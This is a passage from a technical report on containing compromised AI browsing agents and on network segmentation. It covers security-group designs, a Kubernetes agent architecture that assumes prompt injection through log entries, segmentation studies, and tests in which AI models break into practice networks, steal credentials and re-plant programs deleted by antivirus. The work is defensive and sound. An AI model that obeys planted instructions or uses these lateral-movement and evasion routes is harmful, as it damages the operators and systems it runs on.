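| PostgreSQL, cache, model gateway and inference node | Blocked | Depends on their security groups | Blocked | Blocked |
| Docker host | Blocked, unless it is the browser's own node | Depends on its security group | Blocked | Blocked |
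| API server at a private address | Blocked, but needs testing | Depends on its security group | Blocked | Blocked |
| API server at a public address that accepts all callers | Open, unless the proxy refuses | Open | Open | Open, unless the firewall refuses |
| Services on the browser's own machine | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Cloud metadata service | Blocked | Open | Open | Absent on a company's own hardware |
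| Internal systems after a takeover of the browser's cluster | Open | Depends on their security groups | Blocked | Blocked |

Peering with loose security groups is the weakest of the four, even though it uses a separate VPC. A strict network policy in a shared cluster blocks more connections at first, but stops helping once the attacker controls the cluster. A private endpoint and a default-deny policy in the browser's own cluster would cover most of each other's gaps. The policy would stop pods from reaching the metadata service, and the VPC boundary would still be in place if the attacker got past the policy.

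None of the designs blocks connections to a public address by itself. If the API server or a hosted database accepts connections from the internet, the browser can reach it as it would any website. The operator can restrict who may connect to that address or configure the proxy to block connections to it.

Outside services sometimes admit a customer by its IP address alone. If the browser shares an outgoing address with production systems, those services would admit the browser too. Giving the browser its own outgoing address avoids this.

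### Agents with no route to the API server

Some agents need to change internal systems, so they cannot be completely isolated from them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) proposes an architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. It assumes that an attacker who plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a log entry, gains full control of the agent's actions.

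The agent's pod can connect only to the cluster's DNS service, the address of one AI model and a gateway. It has no route to the API server. To restart a program, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which checks the requested tool and the details of the request. A separate tool server holds the Kubernetes credentials and carries out approved requests. The API server then applies its own rules to the change.

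In one example, one agent reads logs and another plans actions. An attacker writes a log entry with an instruction to shut down a shop's checkout service by reducing it to zero copies. If the planning agent still requests this, the gateway rejects the request because its rules forbid zero copies. If the gateway is misconfigured, the API server rejects the request for the same reason.

Programs that the agent writes run in separate sandboxes, which have no service account token and normally no outgoing connections. The sandboxes use either gVisor, which handles most system calls outside the host's kernel, or Kata Containers, which gives each pod a small virtual machine. Both make it harder for an attacker to reach the node, where network policies are no longer reliable.

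Podala Narasimha also uses a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, which Meta developed further, that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with the outside or change something. A browser on the open web cannot avoid untrusted input or outside communication, so the operator has to remove its access to sensitive systems. Network isolation is one way to do that.

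In this architecture, the gateway is a very attractive target because it is the one internal program the agent can always reach. The attacks on LiteLLM show how much a flaw in a gateway can expose. The API server's separate check limits what an attacker can do through the gateway, but they might still misuse any action the rules permit.

The example policy also has a smaller gap, because it lets the agent look up any domain name and so leaves DNS available for sending data out. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that data can also leave through the permitted connection to the AI model. A stricter DNS rule would close the DNS path, but the agent cannot work without its connection to the model.

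The work is a design study with no measurements or red-team results. Podala Narasimha proposes testing each layer by turning off those above it and checking whether it stops the attack on its own. Until someone runs these tests, the claim that the layers fail independently rests on reasoning from their rules. An attacker who controls the cluster could remove both the network policy and the API server's rules, so some of the layers share a weakness.

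### What still joins separated networks

Two networks with no route between them can still depend on the same services, and an attacker may be able to cross through those. Tuttle gives the examples of a DNS service that remains available in an otherwise disconnected sandbox and a trusted package service that an attacker uses as a relay. In the reference deployment, the likeliest links are:

- Shared credentials. A cloud key that works in both environments lets an attacker reach production storage without crossing the company's network.
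- Package proxies. Both sides may download software from the same internal store. If the browser's side can add files to it, an attacker could plant a package that a production machine later installs.
- Build systems. A server that builds and installs software on both sides usually has powerful credentials for each, so it can carry an attack across any boundary.
- Logging. Browsers often send logs to a central server, which gives an attacker an open connection and a way to plant text that another agent may read.
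- Administrators' machines. A laptop that can manage both networks connects them whenever its owner uses it, and an attacker who controls it inherits that access.

The defences vary with the link. Production can use a package store that the browser's side cannot write to. A collector can fetch logs from the browser's network, so that the browser never connects to the log server. Kreutzmann forbids administrators from browsing the web with their administrator accounts, which removes one way for an attacker to reach those accounts.

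Keeping credentials out of the browser also helps. Vercel's firewall adds an API key to a permitted request after it has left the sandbox, so code inside the sandbox cannot read the key. An attacker who controls the sandbox can still send permitted requests, but cannot copy the key to use elsewhere. Tuttle also suggests changing access during a task, for example by allowing package downloads during setup and blocking them before untrusted code runs.

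### Costs in latency, money and upkeep

A proxy adds a step to every web request, and a gateway adds one to every action. The delay is probably small for a browsing agent, which already waits for pages to load and a model to respond, but heavy traffic can be harder to handle. Podala Narasimha notes Microsoft's warning that performance slows with its name-based rules above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one pod. gVisor slows programs that make many system calls. Starting a fresh sandbox for each task also takes time, although Google keeps some ready and can supply one in under a second.

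Many of the filters are free. AWS does not charge extra for security groups, though Microsoft charges for name-based rules. Traffic between peered VPCs on AWS is free within one availability zone, which is a group of data centres in the same area. AWS's *VPC peering* says that normal transfer charges apply between zones and regions, so a browser that returns many large screenshots could become expensive if its orchestrator is in another zone or region. A separate VPC usually means paying for another NAT gateway, and a private endpoint service means paying for a load balancer. A second cluster adds the cost of machines that may be idle for much of the day.

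Upkeep is probably the largest burden, because someone has to decide who may connect to each new service. AWS's *Amazon VPC-to-Amazon VPC connectivity options* describes peering as difficult to manage at scale. Each new VPC may need several connections, and every address range has to be unique. Kubernetes policies avoid some of this work by using labels, but they can stop applying without warning when someone changes a label.

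Strict rules also block useful work. Podala Narasimha describes a tool that can no longer fetch documentation under default deny. Frequent approval requests can tire the people who answer them, and rules spread across several systems can become inconsistent. Adeboye recommends logging blocked connections, which helps an operator tell an attack from a missing rule. Without that information, a team under pressure may open the whole range.

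## Models and controlled tests of network segmentation

Strict network rules cost money and require upkeep, so an operator needs some idea of how much the rules hinder an attacker. Some researchers estimate this from a map of the network. Others attack a practice network, and a few run the attack both with and without internal filters.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the moves open to an attacker. In its simplest form, each machine is a point, and an arrow from one machine to another means that an attacker who controls the first can try to take over the second. Each arrow is labelled with the probability that the attempt succeeds. A rule that blocks a connection removes an arrow.

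As a made-up example, suppose the browser in the reference deployment can connect to the PostgreSQL database, and an attack over that connection works 30% of the time. If the operator blocks the connection, the attacker has to take over the orchestrator first and attack the database from there. If each of those steps works 30% of the time, the chance of completing both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is 70% lower than with the direct connection.

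That calculation assumes the two steps are independent, but in practice success at the first often changes the odds at the second. The orchestrator probably stores the database password because it uses the database. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator can then log in with certainty, so the chance of reaching the database is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, the same as before the operator added the filter. Microsoft's August account describes attackers who broke into a LiteLLM gateway and got into its database this way.

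The second number should be the chance that an attacker who already controls the orchestrator can take the database. Shared passwords raise this chance, and so does running the same unpatched software on both machines. To get the full benefit of a detour, an operator has to make the second step hard for an attacker who has completed the first, for example by limiting what the orchestrator's database account may do.

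The attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of detours. With five separate two-step routes, each with an independent 9% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. That is higher than the 30% chance for the direct connection that the operator removed.

### Segmentation modelled on two real networks

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of analysis to a university network with 300 machines and a life-care organisation's network with 238. It compares a flat version of each network, where every machine can contact every other, with a microsegmented version based on actual firewall rules. One of the paper's four authors works for ditno, which sells microsegmentation.

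The rules cut the number of permitted direct connections between machines from 90,000 to 4,045 in the university's network and from 56,644 to 3,007 in the other. When the researchers also counted the ports open on each connection, the reduction exceeded 99% in both networks. That figure depends on their worst-case assumption that every machine in the flat network might accept connections on all 65,535 ports.

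Segmentation looks much less effective against an attacker who can move in several steps. After segmentation, routes still connected 94.4% of the pairs of machines in the university's network and 72.7% in the other network. The typical route grew from one step to about two, and the longest had three. Services that many machines need, such as backup, DNS and the central login system, kept many connections, so an attacker could use them as stepping stones. In the life-care organisation, three applications also shared one database server.

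A route in this sense only means that the connections exist. To estimate whether an attacker could use them, Basta and colleagues scanned the university's machines for known vulnerabilities and fed the results, with the firewall rules, into a program that works out possible chains of attack. They had no scan of the other network. The program counted the shortest chains from each weakness to each machine an attacker might want:

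- The number of these chains fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455.
- Their average length doubled, from 5 points on the graph to 10.
- The very shortest chains had 2 points both before and after segmentation, and their number fell only from 359 to 265.

The researchers then combined the chains with scores for how easily an attacker could exploit each vulnerability. The estimated risk to a machine fell by 20% on average, far less than the number of chains did. For one machine they examined closely, the probability of compromise fell from 0.8 to 0.64. Segmentation had removed its links to and from dozens of other internal machines, but it still accepted connections from the internet and had the same four vulnerabilities.

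The 20% is probably the most useful of these results to an operator, even though the paper's summary gives improvements of 60 to 90%. An attacker needs only one working chain, so removing a million others helps little if the easiest one remains. All the figures come from calculations, not from attacks on either network.

A simpler measure can hide the same problem. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) defines a network's "segmentedness" as the share of machine pairs that the network's rules stop from communicating directly. An operator can estimate it to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, by testing 97 random pairs, however large the network is. This makes it easy to notice when a network is becoming more open over time. But the university's segmented network would score above 0.9 even though an attacker could still get from almost any machine to almost any other in a few steps. Dube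 acknowledges that the measure ignores such movement. The measure also counts every pair equally, while the operator of the reference deployment cares mostly about seven connections from one browser.

Some measures follow an attacker through several steps. Dube describes one, proposed in 2025, that estimates how likely an attacker is to get from each machine to every other within a chosen number of moves, then averages the results. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, but it requires a probability for every direct move between machines, and these probabilities are hard to measure.

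### Attacks on flat and segmented versions of one network

A controlled test does not depend on guessed probabilities. *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* (2020), by the security company Bishop Fox, reports a test from that year in which its staff attacked the same practice network under four sets of rules. Illumio, which sells segmentation software, paid for the test and built the network.

The network had about 100 machines in Amazon's cloud, arranged as business applications with web, processing and database servers. The attackers started on a machine that accepted connections from the internet. They had to find and copy a particular PostgreSQL database without knowing which rules were in force.

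| Internal rules | Time to reach the data | Connections blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.5 hours | 0 |
| Production and development kept apart | 1.5 hours | 16,902 |
| Each application kept apart | 2.25 hours | 64,033 |
| Each tier of each application kept apart, with a few exceptions | 4.75 hours | 181,772 |

The strictest rules made the attack take 9.5 times as long, but the attackers got the data every time. One login key gave full control of every machine. Illumio and Bishop Fox chose this setup to test the network rules rather than the attackers' skill at finding passwords. This makes the test a large version of the stolen-credential example, in which every step after the first is certain to succeed. The rules also permitted a route to the database through machines that administrators use to reach other machines, so the attackers spent most of the extra hours finding that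 route.

The timings are rough because Bishop Fox tested each set of rules only once. Its first attack on the flat network took four hours, and a repeat took half an hour because the attackers had learned what to look for. The team reasonably used the repeat as its baseline, but experience changed the attack time almost as much as the strictest rules did.

The team also repeated the test of separated applications on larger networks. With 500 machines, the attack took 4.25 hours. With 1,000, the attackers ran their scans in parallel and finished in under two hours. The scans would have taken 11 hours if run one after another.

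In these larger tests, the attackers also found a way to avoid scanning blindly. Illumio's software filtered traffic on each machine, so once they controlled a machine, they could read its firewall rules and see where it was allowed to connect. A filter outside the machine, such as a cloud security group, would not normally reveal its rules to an attacker who controlled only that machine.

A later test, reported in *Network Segmentation Security with the Implementation of Threats* (Bredesen and Mujeye, 2025), had a much clearer result. Infection Monkey, a program that imitates self-spreading malware, compromised every virtual machine in an unsegmented network but did not detect any in a segmented one.

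The two tests are compatible. Segmentation can stop an attack if the filters leave no route that the attacker can find, but it delays the attack if a route remains and the attacker has working credentials. A browser pod that can contact only DNS and a web proxy is closer to the first case, while the browser of an agent that works on internal applications is closer to the second. Infection Monkey follows a fixed program, so its failure is weaker evidence about an attacker who can change plans.

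### AI attackers on practice networks

AI systems can now attack across several machines without human help. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) built 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 machines, some modelled on real intrusions. None had defenders, and each contained known vulnerabilities and at least two valuable targets, such as a database or an important server.

Incalmo divides the work between a language model and ordinary software. The model chooses a general task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and specialised programs carry it out. Other software records the machines found so far and uses an attack graph to suggest possible routes. With Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, Incalmo reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks within five tries. In 28 networks, it succeeded on all five. The same model typing its own commands succeeded in only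 3 networks.

The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each in model fees. In a network based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Incalmo took over a web server, found credentials stored there in plain text, and used them to copy data from all 48 databases. With the credentials, the second step was almost certain to succeed, as in the orchestrator example.

The three failures involved network boundaries. The attacker had to scan those networks once from outside and again from a machine inside, because some services were visible only from within. The model did not seem to account for scans from different places giving different results. Singer and colleagues think better software for tracking network segments could fix this. Operators should not rely on this weakness lasting, particularly with newer models.

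The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps across several machines. The steps include finding credentials, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar software works. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that AISI estimates human experts would need about 20 hours.

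At that time, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5, which does modestly better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

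If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 60% chance of completing all 32 steps would have to succeed at each about 98.4% of the time. Five more such steps would lower its overall chance only to about 55%. Real steps vary in difficulty, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that ordinary extra steps do little to stop such a model when nobody is defending the network.

AISI describes its ranges as small and undefended, and gives the model access to a first machine. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used harder conditions. Its eight practice networks had 156 machines in total, 113 of them decoys that did not lead to the target. Each network had three to seven subnetworks, and the attacker often had to take over one machine to reach the next. Some networks had antivirus software, honeypots (fake services that raise an alarm when someone connects) or a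 simulated defender who reacted to suspicious activity.

GPT-5.5 was the best of six models and completed 31.7% of the tasks on average, or 43.9% if a task counted as solved when any of three attempts succeeded. Its success rate was 46.3% when it was given a map of the network and details of the network's weaknesses. Models often wasted time on decoys. In one network they took over an internal wiki but did not search it for the credentials for the next system. An experienced human attacker would probably have searched the wiki first.

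None of these AI tests compared a flat network with a segmented version of the same one. Their networks differed in layout, vulnerabilities and number of targets, so a lower score on one network cannot show that its internal filters caused the difference. A controlled test would give the same AI attacker the same machines, vulnerabilities and budget, and change only the filters. It should also compare shared passwords with separate ones, because Bishop Fox's test shows how much a single key can weaken filters.

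This experiment could use Incalmo and its practice networks, which are public. Five attempts on each of the 40 networks, with and without internal firewalls, would total 400 attempts and cost at most about $6,000 in model fees at the prices Singer and colleagues paid. For the results to apply directly to browser compromise, the attacks should also start from a browser pod; neither the human nor the AI tests started there.

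### Persistence and detection

The simple attack graph understates the risk from an attacker who can retry a step that has a 30% chance of success. If attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of reaching the database by the direct path, and a 61% chance by the two-step path if the attacker has to start again after every failure. But attackers usually keep the machines they have taken. In that case, the extra step doubles the average number of attempts needed from about 3.3 to 6.7, without preventing the attack.

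Automation reduces the human effort this work takes. A human team might give up after two days of failures, whereas a company or criminal group can run many copies of an AI agent at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, with separate estimates for the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. The models suggest that AI raises all four, though the paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. An operator who considers only the chance of success per attempt would therefore underestimate the risk.

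The tests with AI attackers support part of this argument. GPT-5.5's score in the practice networks rose by 12 percentage points when it had three attempts instead of one. In one attempt it failed to break into a messaging server with a standard tool, but in another it wrote its own exploit and succeeded. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and found that they would probably do better with more.

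Repeated attempts will still fail, however, if the database has no flaw that the attacker can exploit and the password is secret, or if a filter has removed the last route. Persistence helps an attacker much more against obstacles that depend on luck or effort than against a missing connection.

Bishop Fox makes the common argument that, even when segmentation does not stop an attacker, the extra steps make detection more likely. In its strictest test, the filters blocked 97% of the attackers' attempted connections. Most of those attempts would have looked unusual to a defender, but the test had no defenders to respond to them.

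Suppose we change the earlier example so that the defenders have a 10% chance of catching and removing the attacker on each attempt, before it can work. If not caught, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time and can try again after a failure. The attacker then has a 73% chance of completing one step and a 53% chance of completing two. If the defenders catch half of all attempts, these chances fall to 23% and 5%. Without any detection, an attacker who keeps trying eventually completes both steps, so the second step only adds delay.

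AI attackers leave signs that defenders can detect. Liu and colleagues saw them repeatedly connect to honeypots and leave warnings in logs. But the agents recovered from some defences. When antivirus software deleted a program they had planted, they altered it and quickly regained access. The networks with defenders differed in layout from those without, so the results do not show how much the defenders reduced the agents' success. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

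A fast attack can still succeed after it is detected if people respond slowly. A security team that needs an hour to investigate an alarm would have been too late to stop any of the successful Incalmo attacks. Automatic blocking helps, and segmentation gives it better signals, because a browser pod normally has no reason to contact a database and any attempt is therefore suspicious. To get these signals, the operator needs a filter that logs blocked connections, which the standard Kubernetes policies do not do. In *Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network*, Ankrah (2026) found that segmentation shortened the time from the first unauthorised attempt to containment in a Windows test network with web and database servers.

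Software can also look for suspicious logins. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, tested a detection system on a real network's login records that included a planned attack by security testers. The network had 17,684 computers. About 91% of the system's detections were correct, and it found 87% of the malicious events. The median time from detection to a person approving a response was 6.3 seconds, which is fast enough to interrupt any of the attacks described here if an analyst is always ready to approve.

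The system starts investigating when one machine makes more than 25 logins within ten seconds. Bishop Fox's attackers, who tried one key on machine after machine, might well have triggered an investigation. An attacker who takes the database password from the orchestrator needs only one login, from a machine that logs in to that database all day.

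## Measurements of isolation in deployed clusters

Researchers chose the filters in the tests above, but in a real cluster the filtering that a compromised browser faces depends largely on which software the operator installs and how much of it they leave at its default settings.

### How "Inside Job" tested 287 applications

Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Job*, looked for network misconfigurations in 287 open-source Kubernetes applications. They assume an attacker who controls one container and can use the cluster's network, but is not root and cannot use the Kubernetes API. They also assume that the operator has secured the cluster well enough to prevent an easy takeover of a node. An attacker who can run code in the reference deployment's browser pod would be in much the same position if the pod had no service account token.

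The applications came as Helm charts from six organisations. Bitnami and Banzai Cloud package software for others to install. Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency (EEA) write charts for their own systems. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the Prometheus Community publish charts for production use. The researchers chose actively maintained charts that ran with few or no changes to their default settings, and left out any that needed a particular cloud provider.

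For each chart, the researchers read the configuration files, installed the application in an empty cluster and recorded which ports it opened. They did this twice to catch port numbers that change at every start. They compared labels across all the charts to find clashes that would appear only when applications share a cluster.

They found 634 misconfigurations, and 90% of the applications had at least one:

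| Misconfiguration | Number | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| No active network policy | 241 | Any pod in the cluster can connect |
| Open port missing from the configuration | 188 | The operator may not know that it needs a filter |
| Declared port that the program does not open | 67 | An attacker inside that container can listen there and receive traffic meant for the program |
| Labels shared by different components | 57 | Traffic or network rules may apply to the wrong pods |
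| Kubernetes service with a wrong port reference | 35 | Requests fail, or may reach an attacker who has opened the port |
| Port number that changes at every start | 35 | A rule has to cover a wide range of ports |
| Pod on the host network | 11 | Network policies usually do not apply |

In Concourse, a program that builds and tests software, the web server controls worker machines through tunnels, each with its own port. Only the web server should be able to use these ports, but they were missing from the configuration and every pod in the cluster could connect to them. The researchers used them to start containers of their choice and edit running jobs. An attacker with code execution in a browser pod could have done the same.

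### Which applications come with active policies

Of the 287 applications, 241 (84%) had no active network policy when installed. All 19 of the EEA's charts and 25 of Wikimedia's 27 had active policies, but few from the other four organisations did. Bitnami had written policies for 48 of its 158 charts, but almost all were off by default and filter no traffic unless the user enables them.

Some chart maintainers told Bufalino and colleagues that writing network policies is the user's job. One advised security-conscious users to start with "allow nothing" and add permissions based on real traffic. Another thought policies were too specific to each user to belong in a shared chart. Bufalino and colleagues call omitting the policies unsafe and "fundamentally incorrect". The maintainers are right that a database's packager cannot know which of a company's programs should connect to it, but the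 packager does know which ports the database uses and could ship a policy that closes all the others.

A large organisation can generate network policies automatically, as Wikimedia does. Its charts declare only the ports that other components need, and a custom tool turns those declarations into policies. Nearly half of its applications open undeclared ports, which the researchers counted as misconfigurations even though Wikimedia's policies are supposed to block access to them.

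A chart can have a policy that blocks too little. The researchers turned on every policy they could find, across 101 charts, and tested again. In 18 charts, other pods could still reach misconfigured ports. Eight of these were EEA charts, whose policies had been on from the start. Some strict policies had no effect because they applied to pods on the host network.

Bufalino and colleagues conclude that policies failed to fix the misconfigurations "in most cases". Their counts suggest a milder problem, since 83 of the 101 charts had no reachable misconfigured port left. However, some of those charts may have had none to begin with. The tests also covered only one application at a time, and a shared cluster would give an attacker more ports to try.

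### The proposed fixes

The researchers advise chart authors to declare every open port, use fixed port numbers and unique labels, and enable network policies by default. They advise operators to check that the policies are active and to watch which ports programs actually open. The researchers' tool makes these checks by comparing a chart's configuration with the running application.

The researchers also tested 11 existing security tools, most of which detected only missing policies or host networking. They chose the test charts to represent their own list of misconfigurations, so the comparison favours their tool. Still, a tool that reads only configuration files cannot find a port that the files don't mention. Official checklists give little guidance on network isolation. The CIS benchmark, a widely used security standard for Kubernetes, has 30 recommendations about the API server and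 two about network policies, one of which is only that every namespace have some policy.

By the time of publication, developers had fixed misconfigurations in 30 applications. Operators can limit what a compromised browser reaches without waiting for the remaining fixes. A default-deny policy on the browser pod's outgoing connections also blocks connections to undeclared and changing ports in other pods, except host-network pods on the browser's own node.

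Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, ran three scanning tools on 73 projects from the official Helm repository and compared an early version of each with its stable release. Some operational problems became less common as projects matured, but serious security misconfigurations often persisted or reappeared, so waiting for a project to mature may not help much.

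### Surveys of companies' clusters and cloud accounts

*Inside Job* measured software as published. Operators can add their own policies, so the 84% figure is not the share of real clusters without isolation. Surveys by cloud software vendors come closer to measuring real deployments, though they often measure something slightly different.

Organisations most often separate their applications with namespaces (88%), followed by separate clusters (65%) and labels (31%), and many use more than one method, according to Komodor's *2025 Enterprise Kubernetes Report* (2025). Neither namespaces nor labels filter traffic unless someone adds a network policy. Separate clusters give better protection, but only if the browser and the database are in different clusters.

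The best figures on the metadata service come from Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software. Datadog Security Labs reported that the share of Amazon virtual machines that accept only IMDSv2 rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, used data from thousands of organisations and put the share at about half by 2025.

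These figures are more relevant to request forgery than to code execution in a pod, which IMDSv2 doesn't stop. The limit on network hops matters more against code execution, and its default varies. Datadog Security Labs found that one Amazon machine image sets it to two, which lets containers use the instance metadata service.

Companies can also make stolen cloud credentials less useful by accepting credentials only from expected networks or accounts, which Datadog calls a data perimeter. In September 2026, 55% of organisations had one on AWS, up from 40% a year earlier, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). But Datadog counts any policy that checks either where a request comes from or which account the caller belongs to. A policy that checks only the account would still accept that account's credentials after an attacker stole them from a browser, wherever the attacker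 used them. At most 55% of organisations therefore had a network restriction.

In the same study, the median cloud service had 4 known high or critical vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November. Datadog attributes the rise to AI models that are good at finding flaws. Not all of these flaws are exploitable over the network, but the rise makes open internal ports a greater concern, because an attacker who can connect to many services has more chances to find a flaw that is.

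The vendors drew these samples from their own customers or users. Companies that pay for security monitoring may be more careful than average, or they may have larger and messier systems. The vendors also sell products for the problems they measure, which gives them a reason to choose alarming figures.

### Counts of services on the public internet

Internet scans are not limited to a vendor's customers, because anyone can try to connect to a public address. *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026) reports that the threat-monitoring company Flare found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers listed on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. About 3,100 of them, or 1.5%, let anyone in without a password. Attackers had already wiped 1,416 of these and left ransom notes.

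Open Redis servers are more common. In October 2025, about 330,000 Redis servers were exposed to the internet, and about 60,000 of them had no authentication, according to Wiz's *RediShell*. Wiz also found that 57% of cloud environments install Redis from container images. This matters inside a cluster because the official image turns off Redis's protected mode.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in one passage and over 200,000 in another, up from a few thousand in Oligo's original research. Some were honeypots, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Oligo sells software that protects such systems.

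Counts of model servers depend heavily on the method:

- Hou and colleagues looked for 15 kinds of model-serving software and found 320,102 public services, according to *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025).
- The security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. They saw 36% of them only once, and about 23,000 formed a lasting core, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*.
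- An earlier Censys scan found about 10,600 Ollama servers, of which only 1,500 answered a test prompt. Over a quarter did not use the default port, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them, according to Censys' *Ollama Drama*.
- The same Shodan search returned 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and over 25,000 in April 2026. The blogger insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, thinks that part of the increase came from Shodan getting better at recognising them.

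The number of Ollama servers open at any one time is therefore probably in the tens of thousands, not 175,000. Many of the hosts in the SentinelOne and Censys study were probably hobbyists' machines rather than company inference nodes, since about a third were on telecom or residential networks.

Exposed Docker APIs appear to be much rarer, but the count is old. In *CRITICAL*, Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, reports finding 551 in July 2022 by checking a single port. Attackers still look for them. Gilvarg, a researcher at Akamai, reports that in August 2025 the company's honeypots caught malware that breaks in through exposed Docker APIs and then blocks other attackers from using them.

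### Why public exposure says little about internal reachability

Internet scans miss services that accept connections only from a private network, but a browser pod on that network can reach them. If a company opens its Docker API only to its own VPC, Shadowserver would not count the API as exposed, but an attacker in a browser pod on that VPC could use it to take over the Docker host.

During a security test, Flare found that a company had 12 MongoDB servers. Two were exposed to the internet, and both contained ransom notes. An internet scan would have missed the other ten, and whether those required passwords would matter a great deal to an attacker inside the network.

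The share of MongoDB servers without a password is probably higher on private networks than the roughly 1.5% found on the internet. Attackers constantly search the internet for open databases and wipe them. Flare put several unprotected servers online as bait, and all of them had ransom notes within days. Ransom attacks had hit 46% of the 65,907 exposed database systems in a five-year dataset described in *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (Paganini, 2026). Owners who lose their data this way have a strong reason to add a password or take the server offline, while an open database on a private network can go unnoticed for years.

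Public exposure can also fall while internal exposure stays the same. The cloud security company Sysdig (2025) reported that its customers ran many more AI workloads but exposed a smaller percentage of them to the internet. Moving an inference server from a public address to a shared cluster removes it from internet scans and protects it from outsiders, but not from a compromised browser in the same cluster.

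The number of exposed servers a scan finds also depends on which addresses it covers. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) scanned IPv6 addresses and confirmed only one exposed Ollama server. The researchers warn against concluding that exposure is rare, because they scanned mainly routers and gateways.

### What CISA's testers found inside networks

Penetration testers try to move through a network from the inside, so their results bear more directly on lateral movement. CISA runs such tests on public bodies and companies that operate critical infrastructure, and publishes some of the results.

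CISA (2023) reports that in one test its team maintained persistent access to a large infrastructure organisation and moved between several geographically separate sites, although the organisation had mature security.

Another test, at a federal agency in 2023, began with an unpatched web server in a group of machines running the Oracle Solaris operating system. The team could not move from there to the agency's Windows network because it had no working credentials. It got in by phishing instead, found an administrator's credentials and took over the whole domain, the system that manages accounts and computers, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*.

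Nadeau (2024) reports that the agency had not properly firewalled or segmented its perimeter network, which let the team move between the Solaris and Windows systems. A lack of credentials delayed the team, but once it had them, there was no filter to stop it. The agency's defenders learned of the intrusion about five months in, when CISA told them. CISA advised organisations to use "robust network segmentation".

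In a third test, published in November 2024, the organisation did have a buffer zone between the internet and its internal network. It had asked for the test, according to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. MeriTalk reports that the team got in through a remote-control program that earlier testers had left on a server, then went through the buffer zone to take over the domain and reach several sensitive business systems. HSToday lists a lack of robust segmentation among the causes.

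Three organisations are too few to estimate how common weak segmentation is, and CISA may choose to publish the tests with the most useful lessons. The later two tests focused mainly on domain takeover, so they provide only indirect evidence about Kubernetes. Still, the tests show that large organisations with security teams can leave internal paths open, including behind a zone that looks like a barrier on a network diagram.

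### The likely starting state of a shared cluster

A cluster built from public Helm charts with their default settings, with each application in its own namespace, will probably have almost no filtering of traffic between pods. Kubernetes allows all such traffic by default, few of the charts restrict it, and namespaces alone do not. A browser pod added to this cluster can probably connect to nearly every other pod, and quite possibly to the metadata service.

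Companies that write their own charts may do much better, as the EEA and Wikimedia did, and companies whose platform team applies default deny to every namespace may too. The measurements do not show how many companies fall into each group. To find out, researchers would have to run a connection test from an ordinary pod in a random sample of company clusters.

An operator can run that test on one cluster in an afternoon. The test should try every port on the other pods, not just those listed in the configuration files.

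## Intrusion reports and what isolation did or would have done

There appears to be no public report of an attacker moving from a browser on a company's servers into its Kubernetes cluster or an inference node. The closest cases cover parts of that path. At Hugging Face, and in an intrusion that Sysdig recorded, attackers got from an exposed program other than a browser to clusters or a database. Attackers used browser flaws against Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, but they targeted employees' browsers and the company caught them early. At SingHealth, a group of public hospitals in Singapore, an attacker went from office workstations to the patient database, and the authorities then cut such workstations off from the web.

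Such an attack may have happened without being publicly reported. Companies publish few detailed accounts of intrusions, and if an orchestrator deletes each browser pod after its task, it may delete the evidence of where an attack began. Attackers have also had easier targets, such as the LiteLLM gateways and Ray clusters that operators left open to the internet.

### How a dataset gave access to a Hugging Face cluster

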